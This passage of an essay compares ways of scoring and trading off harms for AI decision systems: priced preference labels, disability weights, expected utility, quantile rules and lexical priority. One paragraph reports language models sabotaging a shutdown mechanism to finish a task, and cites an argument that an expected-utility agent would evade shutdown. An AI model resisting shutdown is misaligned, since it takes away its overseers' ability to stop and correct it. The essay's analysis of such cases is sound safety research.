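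On held-out judgments, a model trained on the amounts had a squared error 55.92% lower than a model trained by DPO on the order alone. This shows that the amounts follow a pattern a model can learn. It is weaker evidence that they measure importance, because only the first model was trained on the kind of amounts used for scoring. Squared-error training also pulls predictions toward typical amounts, so part of the advantage could appear even if the labelers' amounts were quite noisy.

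A better test is whether the amounts lead to the right choice between models. In one experiment, labelers judged two models that differed on just three prompts, few enough that they could say which model they preferred overall. The method using amounts selected the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, against 83% for DPO. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, the figures were 92% and 33%. This is the most direct support for the theory, though Whitfill and Slocum disclose that they piloted several versions and expanded the one with promising results.

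They also ran simulations in which an existing reward model supplied the true values. Training on the exact differences produced a 50% higher average reward than training on the order. The gains were smaller with real labels, because the prices people give are not exact. The model trained on amounts gave the preferred response 51.6% of the time, against 51.1% for DPO. Weighting each prompt by the labeler's price widened the gap, to 56.7% against 52.8%. DPO did better on differences of style, by 66.7% to 55.6%. This pattern is roughly what we would expect if training on amounts shifts effort from small improvements to large ones. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, the win rate rose from 3.8% to 5.9%, which is a large relative gain, though both models are weak.

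The second theorem assumes that utility is linear in money, meaning each extra dollar is worth the same to the labeler. This is reasonable for a slightly better chatbot answer but fails badly for serious harms. Suppose someone with $10,000 would pay $100 to avoid a broken wrist. Without borrowing, they cannot pay more than $10,000 to avoid dying, so the price they put on avoiding death is at most 100 times the price they put on avoiding the broken wrist, however much worse death is.

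Wealth also varies between labelers. Whitfill and Slocum divide each person's amounts by that person's standard deviation, arguing that multiplying all of r by a positive constant doesn't change which model is preferred. This is true for one person, but when developers pool several people's prices, using a different constant for each person can change the result. Sometimes the change is an improvement. For example, if a rich labeler offers $20 for better phrasing and a poor one offers $10 to correct a dangerous dose, and their standard deviations are $20 and $5, the scaled amounts are 1 and 2, so correcting the dose counts for more. But if the second labeler had seen only trivial improvements, with a standard deviation of ten cents, an offer of twenty cents for a comma would also become 2. Such an extreme case is unlikely with thousands of prompts per labeler, but the scaling still erases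 any real difference in how much the labelers care.

The labelers also stated prices without actually paying them, though Whitfill and Slocum cite earlier research in which stated and real payments did not differ greatly. Exaggerating every price by the same factor would do no harm, because the unit is arbitrary. It would matter if people exaggerated more for improvements that sound important, such as safety corrections, than for ones that sound trivial. Having only five labelers is probably the bigger weakness. They agreed about 67% of the time on a small shared sample, and only one of them priced each training example.

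For some of the labels, the labelers used no money values. They assigned one improvement a value of 1 and valued the others relative to it. This looks more promising than dollars for harms, because a person's savings don't limit their answer. People may still find it hard to judge whether a death is a thousand times worse than a fracture.

### When the order is enough

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, had argued that a reward model only has to get the order right. They call this property order consistency. If r is the true reward and r̂ the learned one, then for any two prompt-response pairs,

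(r̂(x₁, y₁) − r̂(x₂, y₂)) × (r(x₁, y₁) − r(x₂, y₂)) > 0

The two differences always have the same sign, so r̂ is a strictly increasing function of r and puts the same response on top.

Sun and colleagues tested reward models by best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N responses (here 500) to a prompt and the reward model selects one. As an alternative to Bradley–Terry, they trained ordinary classifiers to predict whether a response had won its comparison, without showing them the response it had competed against. Across more than 12,000 runs, with other reward models used in place of human annotators, the classifiers generally did better, though Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. A method can therefore be good at picking responses even if it isn't designed to get choice probabilities right.

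This doesn't conflict with the impossibility theorem. In best-of-N sampling, each prompt gets its own best response, and the choice on one prompt doesn't affect the choice on another. Whitfill and Slocum consider a single set of network weights used for every prompt. Once training adds up rewards across prompts, transforming the rewards can change which weights score highest, even if it preserves the rewards' order. Suppose version A earns true rewards of 10 and 0 on two prompts, and version B earns 4 and 4. A has the higher total, by 10 to 8. Taking square roots preserves the order of all the individual rewards, but the totals become 3.2 for A and 4 for B.

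Sun and colleagues also had their simulated annotators compare responses to different prompts, which produced better reward models, especially when the responses to any one prompt were very similar. These comparisons show which of two responses is better, but the choice between models depends on how much each response could improve, so the missing information about trade-offs is still missing. A mediocre medical answer may be better than a terrible poem even if there is far more to gain from fixing the medical answer. For the dispatch system, the useful question is whether saving the patient on one call matters more than bringing the splints sooner on the others.

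### Disability weights

Health statisticians have been adding up different kinds of harm for decades. The Global Burden of Disease study does this for hundreds of diseases and injuries, in units called disability-adjusted life-years. To get the total for a disease, the study multiplies the years people live with its effects by a disability weight between 0 and 1, then adds the years of life lost to early death. A weight of 0.05 makes twenty years in a condition count as much as one year of life lost. A ranking of conditions from mild to severe would not be enough, because the study adds harms across people and diseases.

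*Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments* reports that the first large set of weights, in 1996, came from ten health experts who valued 483 conditions. Critics objected to relying on so few people, all of them specialists. For the 2010 edition, Salomon and colleagues surveyed the public and collected 379,492 answers to pairwise comparisons of health that people with little or no schooling could make. The results from most of the surveys correlated at 0.9 or above with the pooled results, and the lowest correlation was 0.75, for Bangladesh.

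*Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people* (Haagsma, Maertens de Noordhout and colleagues, 2015) describes the question about health programmes that anchors these results to death. One programme saves 1,000 people from an illness that kills quickly. The other saves between 1,500 and 10,000 people from a non-fatal illness with lifelong effects. Respondents choose the programme they think has the greater benefit. Someone who picks the second programme at 5,000 cases but not at 3,000 implicitly gives the non-fatal illness a weight between 1/5 and 1/3.

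The question about programmes also asks for a pairwise comparison, but its options contain numbers of people. The answers therefore give an exchange rate between deaths and illnesses, which can help set a scale. Researchers used the weights obtained this way for 30 conditions to convert the positions of all 220 into weights.

People find the question hard. In surveys that Haagsma and colleagues ran in Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden, raising the number of illnesses prevented from 1,500 to 10,000 increased the share choosing that programme by only 12 percentage points among the less educated and 19 among the most educated. The answers also varied little between mild and severe conditions. We can't get a usable exchange rate from answers that change so little when the number rises nearly sevenfold. The simple question about who is healthier worked well in the same surveys.

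*Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study* (Salomon, Haagsma and colleagues, 2015) therefore combined the new comparisons with the old ones but kept the earlier anchor. The revised weights cover 235 conditions and draw on 60,890 respondents. The anchor comes from a much narrower group, since only some participants in the 2010 web survey answered the programme questions, and 93% of that survey's participants had higher education. The household surveys in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States omitted those questions. As Salomon and colleagues acknowledge, the agreement between countries does not show that people in them make similar trade-offs between fatal and non-fatal harm. The Dutch weights of Haagsma and Charalampous share this anchor and so have the same limitation.

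The wording of the descriptions also mattered a great deal. In 2010, complete hearing loss had a weight of 0.033. For the 2013 edition, the researchers added the difficulties it causes in communicating and relating to other people, and the weight rose to 0.215. One lost year of life had been equivalent to about thirty years of deafness, and was now equivalent to less than five. The weight for a treated spinal injury below the neck rose from 0.047 to 0.296 after the researchers added incontinence to the description. An AI system that used the earlier weights would have based its trade-offs on the incomplete descriptions, and could not have detected the omissions from the weights alone.

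Ock, Ahn and colleagues (2016), in *Estimation of Disability Weights in the General Population of South Korea*, included "full health" and "being dead" among the conditions that respondents compared in pairs, to avoid a separate anchoring question. This gives death a position on the scale without calculations about programmes, but its distance from the other conditions then depends on how often respondents judge a dead person healthier than a sick one.

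## Choosing between risks of harm

A dispatcher rarely knows exactly what harm a plan will cause. Suppose one plan is certain to leave a patient with a broken limb, while another carries a small chance of death and otherwise causes no harm. Ranking the three outcomes from no harm to death doesn't settle which plan is better, because that depends on the size of the risk and on how much worse death is than a broken limb, and a ranking doesn't show how much worse one outcome is than another. This is the main argument for a scale, since most real choices between harms are choices between risks.

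### Three treatments for tuberculosis

The hypothetical trials in *Counterfactual Harm* show that ranking outcomes can do little to settle which treatment to choose. All patients have latent tuberculosis. Without treatment, one in six dies within a year and the rest stay as they are. Strong antibiotics cure half the patients, with side-effects, and leave the other half with extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis. Weak antibiotics cure one in six without side-effects and leave the others with a strain that resists only weak antibiotics.

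The six outcomes, from worst to best, are death, extensive resistance, lesser resistance, latent infection, a cure with side-effects and a cure without them. We can compare the treatments by giving each outcome a number, multiplying it by the outcome's probability and adding up the results for each treatment.

| Numbers for the six outcomes, worst to best | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics | Best to worst |
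|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 3, 4, 5, 9, 10 | 4.2 | 6.0 | 5.0 | strong, weak, none |
| 0, 1, 5, 8, 9, 10 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 5.8 | none, weak, strong |
| 0, 1, 2, 8, 9, 10 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 3.3 | none, strong, weak |
| 0, 3, 4, 7, 9, 10 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 5.0 | strong, none, weak |
| 0, 1, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 7.5 | weak, none, strong |
| 0, 5, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 6.7 | 7.0 | 7.5 | weak, strong, none |

Every row ranks the outcomes the same way, but together the rows produce all six possible orders of the treatments. The first two numberings come from *Counterfactual Harm*, and the other four produce the remaining orders. Numbering the outcomes from 1 to 6 gives all three treatments a score of 3.5, so a developer who used equal steps by default would conclude that treating the patient makes no difference.

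### A scale from comparisons between lotteries

Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed where the missing sizes could come from. They started with preferences between lotteries and imposed conditions that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists as four axioms. Two are completeness and transitivity, which now have to hold for lotteries as well as for certain outcomes. The other two concern any lotteries L, M and N:

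- Continuity: if L is better than M and M is better than N, then some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.
- Independence: mixing L and M with the same chance of N doesn't change which of them is better.

Stefánsson, in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, adds the often forgotten assumption that only the final probabilities matter. A one in eight chance of death counts the same whether it comes from a single failure or from three failures in a row, each with a one in two chance.

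A system that gives death lexical priority violates continuity, which is a version of the Archimedean condition. Many people feel that no chance of winning £10 could justify any risk to their life, but Stefánsson replies that they would presumably cross a street to pick up a £10 note they had dropped.

The theorem is that preferences satisfy the axioms exactly when some utility function u ranks all lotteries by their expected utility:

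EU(L) = Σ p(x) u(x)

where p(x) is the probability of outcome x under L. Any other function that does this has the form au + b, with a positive. Utility is therefore an interval scale.

Suppose a judge thinks a certain broken limb is better than a 1 in 100 chance of death, but worse than a 1 in 1,000 chance. Further questions narrow the range until the judge considers the broken limb as bad as a 1 in 500 chance of death with no harm otherwise. If no harm has a utility of 0 and death has a utility of −500, this risk has an expected utility of −1, so the broken limb must also have a utility of −1. A different zero or unit would change these numbers, but the loss from a broken limb would still be 1/500 of the loss from a death.

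The judge only makes pairwise comparisons and never has to say how much worse death is. The scale comes from including probabilities in the options, much as exchange rates come from including amounts. By contrast, the learned score in the 99% example made a death only twice as bad as a broken limb.

Each further harm needs one more such comparison, and the axioms then determine every other choice. For instance, a plan with a 30% chance of a broken limb and a separate 1 in 10,000 chance of death has an expected utility of −0.35. A plan whose only risk is a 1 in 1,000 chance of death has an expected utility of −0.5, so the first plan is better. As with learned scores, though, the ratio doesn't show that 500 people's broken limbs are as bad as one person's death.

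### Severity or attitude to risk

Critics of the theory doubt that these ratios measure only how bad the outcomes are. Stefánsson describes two people who value every extra pound equally, yet one accepts an even bet to win or lose £100 and the other refuses it, because they feel differently about gambling. Two dispatchers could likewise agree about how bad deaths and fractures are, while one accepts a risk of death of up to 1 in 500 to avoid a broken limb and the other accepts only up to 1 in 2,000. The theorem gives them ratios of 500 and 2,000, and an observer can't tell from their choices whether they disagree about severity or about risk.

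Some economists reply that utility is only a way of representing choices. That is good enough for a developer who wants a system to take the same risks as a particular judge, but not for one who wants to measure how bad a broken limb is and use the number elsewhere, for example to add up harms across patients.

Many people also violate independence. In Stefánsson's version of a problem that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953, people choose between £2,400 for certain and a 33 in 34 chance of £2,500. Many take the certain amount, but many of the same people choose the £2,500 when offered a 34% chance of £2,400 or a 33% chance of £2,500. The second pair is the first pair mixed with a 66% chance of nothing, so no utility function fits both choices. If nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice requires u(£2,400) to be more than 33/34 of u(£2,500), and the second requires it to be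 less.

Leonard Savage, one of the founders of the theory, made these choices and later decided they were a mistake. Other theorists think they are reasonable, because winning nothing feels worse to someone who turned down a certain £2,400. Whoever is right, the question used to place the broken limb on the scale also involves choosing between a certain outcome and a gamble. If people find an outcome more attractive or more unpleasant because it is certain, that affects the ratio of 1 to 500.

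### Stochastic dominance

A system with only a ranking can still compare some risks. Plan A stochastically dominates plan B if, for every level of harm, A's chance of an outcome at least that bad is no higher than B's, and for some level it is lower. Knowing only that death is worse than a broken limb, we can tell that a plan with a 1% chance of death and a 10% chance of a broken limb dominates one with a 2% chance of death and the same chance of a broken limb.

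*Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance* (Manski and Tetenov, 2023) cites a theorem that one option stochastically dominates another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high under every increasing utility function, and higher under at least one. This makes the dominance rule safe, because it applies only when changing the numbers assigned to outcomes, while keeping their order, can't reverse which option has the higher expected utility. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) recommends stochastic dominance as a general theory of rational choice, partly because it also works for moral theories that only rank options, where multiplying ranks by probabilities makes no sense.

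But dominance leaves many choices open. None of the three tuberculosis treatments dominates another. Strong antibiotics avoid the one in six chance of death, for example, but they raise the chance of extensive resistance or worse from one in six to one in two. Dominance also can't rank a certain broken limb against a risk of death, whether that risk is 1 in 2 or 1 in a billion.

### Medians and other quantiles

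Quantile rules can always compare two plans. They order each plan's possible outcomes from worst to best along a line, give each outcome a share of the line equal to its probability, and compare only the outcomes at a chosen point. The median, for example, is the outcome halfway along. Changing the numbers assigned to outcomes doesn't affect the comparison as long as their order stays the same, because the same outcome remains at the chosen point. Charles Manski proposed the rule in 1988 for this reason, and economists have since derived it from its own axioms, as *A Smoothed GMM for Dynamic Quantile Preferences Estimation* (2026) recounts.

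In *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?* (Manski and Mullahy, 2025), the choice of quantile sets the attitude to risk, as the shape of the utility function does in expected utility theory. A low quantile is cautious and a high one is adventurous. For the tuberculosis patients, each option is best at some quantile. At the 0.1 quantile, the outcomes are death without treatment, extensive resistance with strong antibiotics and lesser resistance with weak ones, so weak antibiotics are best. At 0.4, no treatment is best because the patient still has only a latent infection. At 0.6, strong antibiotics are best because they lead to a cure. *A Rational Decision Maker with Ordinal Utility under Uncertainty* (Han, 2014) criticizes the median as an arbitrary choice for this reason. A quantile rule doesn't need invented magnitudes, but somebody still has to pick the quantile.

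A quantile rule also ignores everything except the outcome at the chosen quantile. A rule that compares medians prefers a 49% chance of death, with no harm otherwise, to a certain bruise. Expected utility falls steadily as the chance of a bad result rises, whereas a quantile doesn't change until that chance crosses a threshold, then drops all at once. Manski and Tetenov note that if a planner must choose between two treatments and judges the procedure by any quantile above the median, tossing a coin counts as a perfect way to choose, because it picks the better treatment half the time.

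The rule can even rank two plans equally when one dominates the other, because both may have the same outcome at the chosen quantile. Manski suggests comparing a second quantile when the first is tied, then a third, and so on. This can break ties, but it doesn't help with the 49% chance of death, because the medians there aren't tied.

For a system that makes many decisions, the biggest problem is probably that the quantiles for single decisions don't generally sum to the quantile for all of them. Suppose a dispatch system uses medians and accepts a 1 in 500 risk of death on each call to spare the patient a bruise. The median number of deaths is zero on any one call but 20 over 10,000 independent calls. The system would cause a pattern of harm that it might reject if it applied the same rule to all the calls together.

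### The option more likely to turn out better

A simpler idea is to choose whichever plan will probably have the better outcome. *Decision-Making under Ordinal Preferences and Comparative Uncertainty* (Dubois, Fargier and Prade, 2013) calls this the first approach that comes to mind for someone who can rank outcomes and say which events are more likely. But this approach can rank plan A above plan B, B above C, and C above A.

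Take three independent plans, each with three equally likely results. Number the nine results by rank, with 9 the best:

| Plan | Ranks of its results |
|---|---|
| X | 2, 4, 9 |
| Y | 1, 6, 8 |
| Z | 3, 5, 7 |

A result of X can be paired with a result of Y in nine equally likely ways. X's 9 is better than all three of Y's results, and its 2 and 4 are each better only than Y's 1, so X turns out better in five of the nine pairings. By the same count, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each with probability 5/9, so whichever plan the system picks, another is more likely to turn out better.

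The circle among plans P, Q and R came from switching between features of the plans. The circle among X, Y and Z comes from ignoring how far apart the results are, even though the results have one complete, transitive ranking. The quantile rules avoid this circle because they give each plan a fixed position. Y ranks first by median, Z by worst case and X by best case.

Such circles don't require near-ties. Vuksanovic and Hildebrand (2020), in *On cyclic and nontransitive probabilities*, report that with three independent options, every link in the circle can have a probability as high as about 0.618. The maximum rises to 2/3 with four options and approaches 3/4 as the number of options grows. A system could therefore avoid circles among independent plans by preferring one plan to another only if it has at least a 75% chance of turning out better, but this would leave many pairs undecided.

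The tuberculosis treatments also form a circle. Between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients do better with strong antibiotics than with no treatment, and between 1/2 and 2/3 do better with weak antibiotics than with strong ones. But between 2/3 and 5/6 do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics. The circle disappears only in the extreme case where the patients who would do worst on one treatment are exactly those who would do best on the other. *Counterfactual Harm* traces the problem to counting small and large benefits equally, so that escaping death counts for no more than escaping side-effects.

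The figures are ranges because no trial can show what would have happened to the same patient on another treatment. Dominance and quantile rules require only the distribution of outcomes under each treatment, which a trial can estimate. The rule of choosing the treatment that will probably turn out better also depends on how a patient's outcomes under different treatments are related.

Dubois and colleagues tried to repair the rule by replacing probabilities with a ranking of how plausible events are. An option wins if the most plausible situation that favors it is more plausible than any that favors its rival. This removes the cycles of strict preference, but they found that the method was either indecisive or led to very risky decisions. For example, if the most plausible outcome is that nothing goes wrong, the method ignores the 1 in 500 chance of death.

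### How far to trust the scale

A defender of ordinal representations can accept these defects but still object that the scale is only as reliable as people's judgments about small probabilities. If a judge can't feel any difference between a 1 in 500 and a 1 in 5,000 chance of death, they might rate a death as 500 or 5,000 times as bad as a broken limb. An expected utility calculation will produce a precise-looking decision from either figure.

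Evidence supports this worry. For a national survey that the UK Department of Transport commissioned in 1991, researchers valued the prevention of non-fatal road injuries both by asking what people would pay and by using standard gambles, such as the question about the broken limb and the risk of death. Jones-Lee, Loomes and Philips (1995) report in *Valuing the Prevention of Non-fatal Road Injuries* that the two methods gave substantially and systematically different values, although both rest on the same theory. At least one set of values must be wrong, but the disagreement alone doesn't show which.

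Asking only about small stakes and extrapolating to large ones is no safer. Stefánsson describes a result by the economist Matthew Rabin. Suppose people would refuse a 50–50 bet to lose $100 or win $105, however rich they were. If they maximize expected utility, they must also refuse a 50–50 bet to lose $2,000 or win any sum. Hardly anyone is that cautious, so a utility function fitted to modest gambles can give absurd predictions for large ones. A scale fitted to choices about bruises and sprains could go wrong in the same way when a system uses it for deaths.

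These are good reasons to distrust a single precise ratio, but they don't make the ordinal rules adequate. Dominance is hard to fault when it applies, and it needs no scale, so a system can use it first. For the remaining choices, a rough scale seems better than a median, which a 49% chance of death doesn't affect. People who can't agree on a ratio of 500 may still agree that a death is between 100 and 10,000 times as bad as a broken limb. For someone who maximizes expected utility, that range makes a 1 in 50 chance of death worse than a certain broken limb, and a 1 in 20,000 chance better. Only risks between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 remain undecided.

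## Harms given strict priority over others

Some people think no number of broken limbs is as bad as one death, so they would reject any ratio between the two, even one given as a range as wide as 100 to 10,000. A system that gives deaths lexical priority over broken limbs compares options by broken limbs only when they tie on deaths. The name comes from dictionaries, which order words by their second letter only when the first letters match.

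The main argument for the rule is that a large enough benefit can outweigh any harm with a finite weight. If a system counts ignoring a shutdown instruction as a loss of 1,000, it will ignore the instruction whenever finishing its task is worth more than that. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* applies this argument to an AI assistant that people want to be able to switch off. Expected utility theory always permits the act with the highest expected utility, so a valuable enough task would justify evading shutdown. The paper proposes giving the shutdown instruction lexical priority over every task. Existing language models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, have sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task.

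With strict priority, developers also don't have to choose a weight. Huang, Wang and Zhang (2026) object in *SPA* that fixed weights between harmlessness and helpfulness don't adapt to the situation, so they can make a model too cautious on one question and too permissive on another.

### When a single number is enough

A scalar utility can express lexical priority not only over a finite list of outcomes but also over unlimited whole numbers of deaths and broken limbs. With d deaths and b broken limbs, one suitable formula is

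u = −(d + b/(b + 1))

One broken limb scores −0.5, a thousand score about −0.999, and one death scores −1. The score for broken limbs never reaches −1, so no number of broken limbs is as bad as a death.

Debreu's result shows that no utility function can represent strict priority between harms that vary continuously. Suppose the first harm is severe pain lasting any length of time up to an hour, and the second is a leak of the patient's records. For each duration, the outcome without the leak must get a higher number than the outcome with it, so there is a gap between the two numbers. Gaps for different durations can't overlap, because less pain with a leak is still better than more pain without one. Every gap contains a fraction, so every duration would need its own fraction. But a duration can be any real number of hours between 0 and 1, and there are more of those than there are fractions,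 so no such utility function exists. If the software rounds the duration of pain to the nearest second, one does exist.

Risk creates the same difficulty with only three outcomes, because probabilities vary continuously even when harms don't. Lexical priority requires any chance of death, however small, to be worse than a guaranteed broken limb. But if the utilities are 0 for no harm, −1 for a broken limb and −K for death, a risk of death smaller than 1 in K has an expected utility above −1. Even if K is a billion, a system that maximizes expected utility will accept a 1 in 2 billion chance of death to avoid the broken limb.

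The formula for whole numbers does much worse because it assigns a broken limb half the loss of a death. A system that maximized the formula's expected value would accept a 49% chance of death to prevent one broken limb.

Replacing expected utility with another formula doesn't help. For each chance of death, the remaining probability can go either to no harm or to a broken limb. This gives two lotteries with a gap between their values, so Debreu's argument applies again. Rounding probabilities to the nearest millionth would allow a finite K of just over a million, but any risk below half a millionth would then count as zero.

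### Lists of numbers compared in order

In 1954, Melvin Hausner dropped the continuity axiom and kept completeness, transitivity and independence (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, 2025). He showed that preferences satisfy those three axioms exactly when each outcome can be given a vector, instead of a single number, so that lotteries are ranked by their expected vectors. The first entries are compared first, and each later entry only breaks ties. In the example, no harm is (0, 0), a broken limb is (0, −1) and a death is (−1, 0). A one in a billion chance of death has an expected first entry of −0.000000001, which is below the broken limb's 0, so it ranks as worse regardless of the second entries.

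Non-Archimedean utilities express the same idea in a number system with infinitely large quantities. If a death has utility −ω, where ω is larger than every ordinary number, then a one-in-a-billion chance of death outweighs any finite loss, because a billionth of ω is also larger than every ordinary number.

Hausner's vectors are unique except that each entry can have a new zero and a new unit, and any multiple of an earlier entry can be added to a later one. Entries have no exchange rate between them, but each entry is still an interval scale for options that tie on all earlier entries. A system that puts preventing death first therefore still needs a measure of how much worse a broken limb is than a leak when it compares risks of those two harms. "Ordinal" is a misleading label for such a system, because only the order of its levels is independent of the size of the harms.

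Hausner's theorem doesn't settle how many entries a vector needs. Shakerinava and colleagues identify a condition, Safety First, under which two are enough. There is one kind of catastrophic outcome, written o†, and all other outcomes are safe. For any lotteries p and q over safe outcomes, and any probability ε above zero,

ε o† + (1 − ε) p ≺ q

where ≺ means "is worse than". Even the best safe lottery becomes worse than the worst one once it includes the slightest chance of catastrophe. If continuity still holds among safe lotteries, a safe outcome gets the vector (0, u′), where u′ is its ordinary utility, and the catastrophe gets (−1, 0). The system first minimizes the probability of catastrophe. It maximizes expected utility only among options for which that probability is exactly equal.

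Extending the theory to series of decisions, which Shakerinava and colleagues call lexicographic Markov decision processes, requires a further assumption that past events don't change preferences about what happens next. In their illustration, an agent has four moves, and leaving certain states carries a 10% chance of catastrophe. From one starting point, the agent gives up the high rewards on the right because going left is safer, but it goes right from another starting point where both directions are equally safe.

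The two-entry version works better for a single kind of disaster than for harms that can be counted. Safety First makes the catastrophe the worst possible outcome, so if one death is a catastrophe, two deaths cannot be worse. In a series of decisions, nothing that happens after the catastrophe affects the utility. A dispatch system designed this way would gain no utility from saving its remaining callers after the first death. Developers can avoid this by returning to Hausner's general form and using the expected number of deaths as the first entry.

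### Large weights as a shortcut

Optimizing several goals in strict order is still hard, as Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge, so a single large weight is tempting:

u = λ × safety + helpfulness

This reproduces strict priority if λ times the smallest possible safety gap is greater than the range of helpfulness. With a smallest gap of 0.01 and a helpfulness range of 10, λ must exceed 1,000. The proof by Huang and colleagues uses a cruder bound, twice the largest absolute helpfulness score divided by the smallest gap. This bound is also 1,000 if helpfulness runs from −5 to 5, but it is 2,000 if helpfulness runs from 0 to 10, even though adding 5 to every score changes no choice. If safety gaps can be arbitrarily small, no λ works, because a large enough difference in helpfulness can outweigh any gap smaller than 10/λ.

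Self-Priority Alignment (SPA) trains a language model without using λ. The model writes several answers to a prompt and scores each for harmlessness and helpfulness in whole numbers from 1 to 10. It then writes an improved answer, and SPA keeps the prompt only if the model scores this answer above all the others on both measures. SPA pairs the answers and marks the more harmless one in each pair as better, using helpfulness only to break ties, then trains the model on these pairs.

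Huang and colleagues applied SPA to two small open models. GPT-4o scored Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers to 500 test prompts from the SafeRLHF dataset. Harmlessness rose from 9.62 to 9.90 and helpfulness from 5.23 to 7.14. On unfamiliar questions from WildGuard, another set of safety prompts, the same model's harmlessness rose from 8.22 to 9.29, but its helpfulness fell from 6.11 to 5.26.

SPA's gains probably come from the improved answers and the filtering rather than from strict priority. Huang and colleagues also trained a model on pairs ranked by a weighted sum, with harmlessness counting nine times as much as helpfulness. With whole-number scores from 1 to 10, this ranks answers almost exactly as strict priority does, since one extra point of harmlessness counts as much as the entire range of helpfulness. The model matched SPA's harmlessness score of 9.90 on SafeRLHF but scored only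 6.17 for helpfulness.

The training pairs also contain less conflict between harmlessness and helpfulness than the method's name suggests. In every pair that includes the improved answer, the same answer wins on both. Among the remaining pairs, SPA gives more weight to those with a larger difference in total score, which counts harmlessness and helpfulness equally. If one answer scores 9 for harmlessness and 4 for helpfulness, and another scores 7 and 6, both total 13 and the pair has no influence on training, even though choosing between them directly tests which goal comes first.

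Even the evaluation of SPA depends on how harmlessness is traded off against helpfulness. A version trained with ordinary DPO scored 9.96 for harmlessness and 5.80 for helpfulness on SafeRLHF, against 9.90 and 7.14 for the full version. Strict priority for harmlessness favors the DPO version because it leads by 0.06. Huang and colleagues favor the full version for its better balance, as does a weighted sum if λ, the weight on harmlessness relative to helpfulness, is below about 22. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the judge, the DPO version scored lower for harmlessness, at 8.53 against 9.48. Strict priority would have decided the first comparison on a difference that may well have been noise.

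### Ranked norms in trolley problems

*MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses large weights to judge how well software agents follow ranked moral norms. The benchmark contains 98 small grid worlds based on the trolley problem. In one, a trolley will kill five people if the agent does nothing. The agent can switch it to a track where it kills three, or push a bystander in front of it, which kills the bystander and saves the five. If the norm against harming someone personally ranks above the norm of minimizing deaths, the agent should switch the trolley to the other track.

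An agent gets a score from 0 to 1 for each norm. Rosen and colleagues choose weights so that a small difference on a higher norm, such as 0.01, outweighs all the lower norms combined. With two norms, the weights are 200 and 1, and with three, they are 20,200, 200 and 1. In the trolley example, the weighted average is 0.997 for flipping the switch, 0.995 for doing nothing and 0.004 for pushing the bystander. Saving two lives changes the score by only 0.002, so actions that score very close to 1 can still differ greatly on the lower norm.

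The weights also allow trade-offs for differences smaller than 0.01. An agent that pushes the bystander once in 1,000 runs and otherwise flips the switch scores 0.996, higher than one that always lets five people die. Strict priority would rank the second agent higher because it never pushes anyone. Many people would probably agree with the weighted score here, which counts against the strict rule it is meant to imitate.

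Rosen and colleagues compared several training methods, none of which optimized the norms in strict order. In all 14 tested combinations of scenario and ranking, the best result came from an agent trained on a scalar, the task reward minus a weighted moral cost. It beat an agent trained to keep moral cost below a limit. However, scores near 1 don't always indicate moral skill. In a scenario involving self-sacrifice, an agent acting at random scored 0.955, while one trained only to finish its task scored 0.192. The random agent probably did well because it seldom broke the top norm.

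### When options almost never tie

The main objection to lexical priority is that almost every act changes somebody's chance of dying. Suppose one ambulance can reach a patient with a broken leg in ten minutes, with a 3.1 in 10 million chance of a fatal crash on the way. A second ambulance would take two hours by quieter roads, with a 3.0 in 10 million chance. A system that gives death strict priority sends the second ambulance. It would do the same if the patient were in agony, or if a hundred patients had broken legs.

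A system that gives death strict priority compares injuries or privacy only when two plans have the same estimated risk of death. Any two plans will differ in that estimate at some decimal place, so the system chooses as if the other harms had no weight. The vector was meant to protect several values, but it ranks plans the same way as a single scalar, the risk of death. Since nobody can estimate these risks to eight decimal places, the choice will often depend on errors in the estimates.

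A defender of strict priority could reply that the system should ignore very small differences in risk. For example, it could treat risks of death as tied if they differ by less than 1 in a million, and then choose the plan with fewer broken limbs.

| Plan | Chance of death, per million | Broken limbs |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3 |
| B | 0.6 | 2 |
| C | 1.2 | 1 |

B is better than A because their risks count as tied and B results in fewer broken limbs. C is better than B for the same reason. But A is better than C because C's risk is more than 1 in a million higher than A's, so the comparisons form a cycle.

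The system could instead compare each plan's risk with that of the safest available plan. It would then choose B from all three plans, since C's risk is too far above A's. But if A became unavailable, B would be the safest and the system would switch to C. The choice between B and C would therefore depend on whether A was available, even though the system wasn't going to use A.

### A ceiling on risk

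A fixed ceiling avoids both of these problems. The system considers only plans with a risk of death of at most 1 in a million, and picks the one that does the least other harm. Shakerinava and colleagues compare such a ceiling with strict priority and with a finite penalty for risk, using an agent that has to reach a target near a danger zone. The agent takes a longer path around the zone under strict priority and a shorter path through it under the penalty. It can take either path under the ceiling, depending on how high the ceiling is.

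However, a system with a ceiling on the risk of death gives no weight to risks below it. It could accept a 0.9 in a million chance of death to spare someone a bruise, but refuse a 1.1 in a million chance of death to prevent a hundred broken limbs.

A ceiling on risk can also give a system a reason to toss a coin. Suppose the ceiling is a 1 in a million chance of death, and a fast plan has a 2 in a million chance while a slow one has none. The fast plan is over the limit, but choosing between the two by coin toss has an overall risk of exactly 1 in a million, which is allowed. Shakerinava and colleagues trace this kind of behavior to the fact that limits on expected cost violate the independence axiom. Strict priority satisfies the axiom and never needs randomization.

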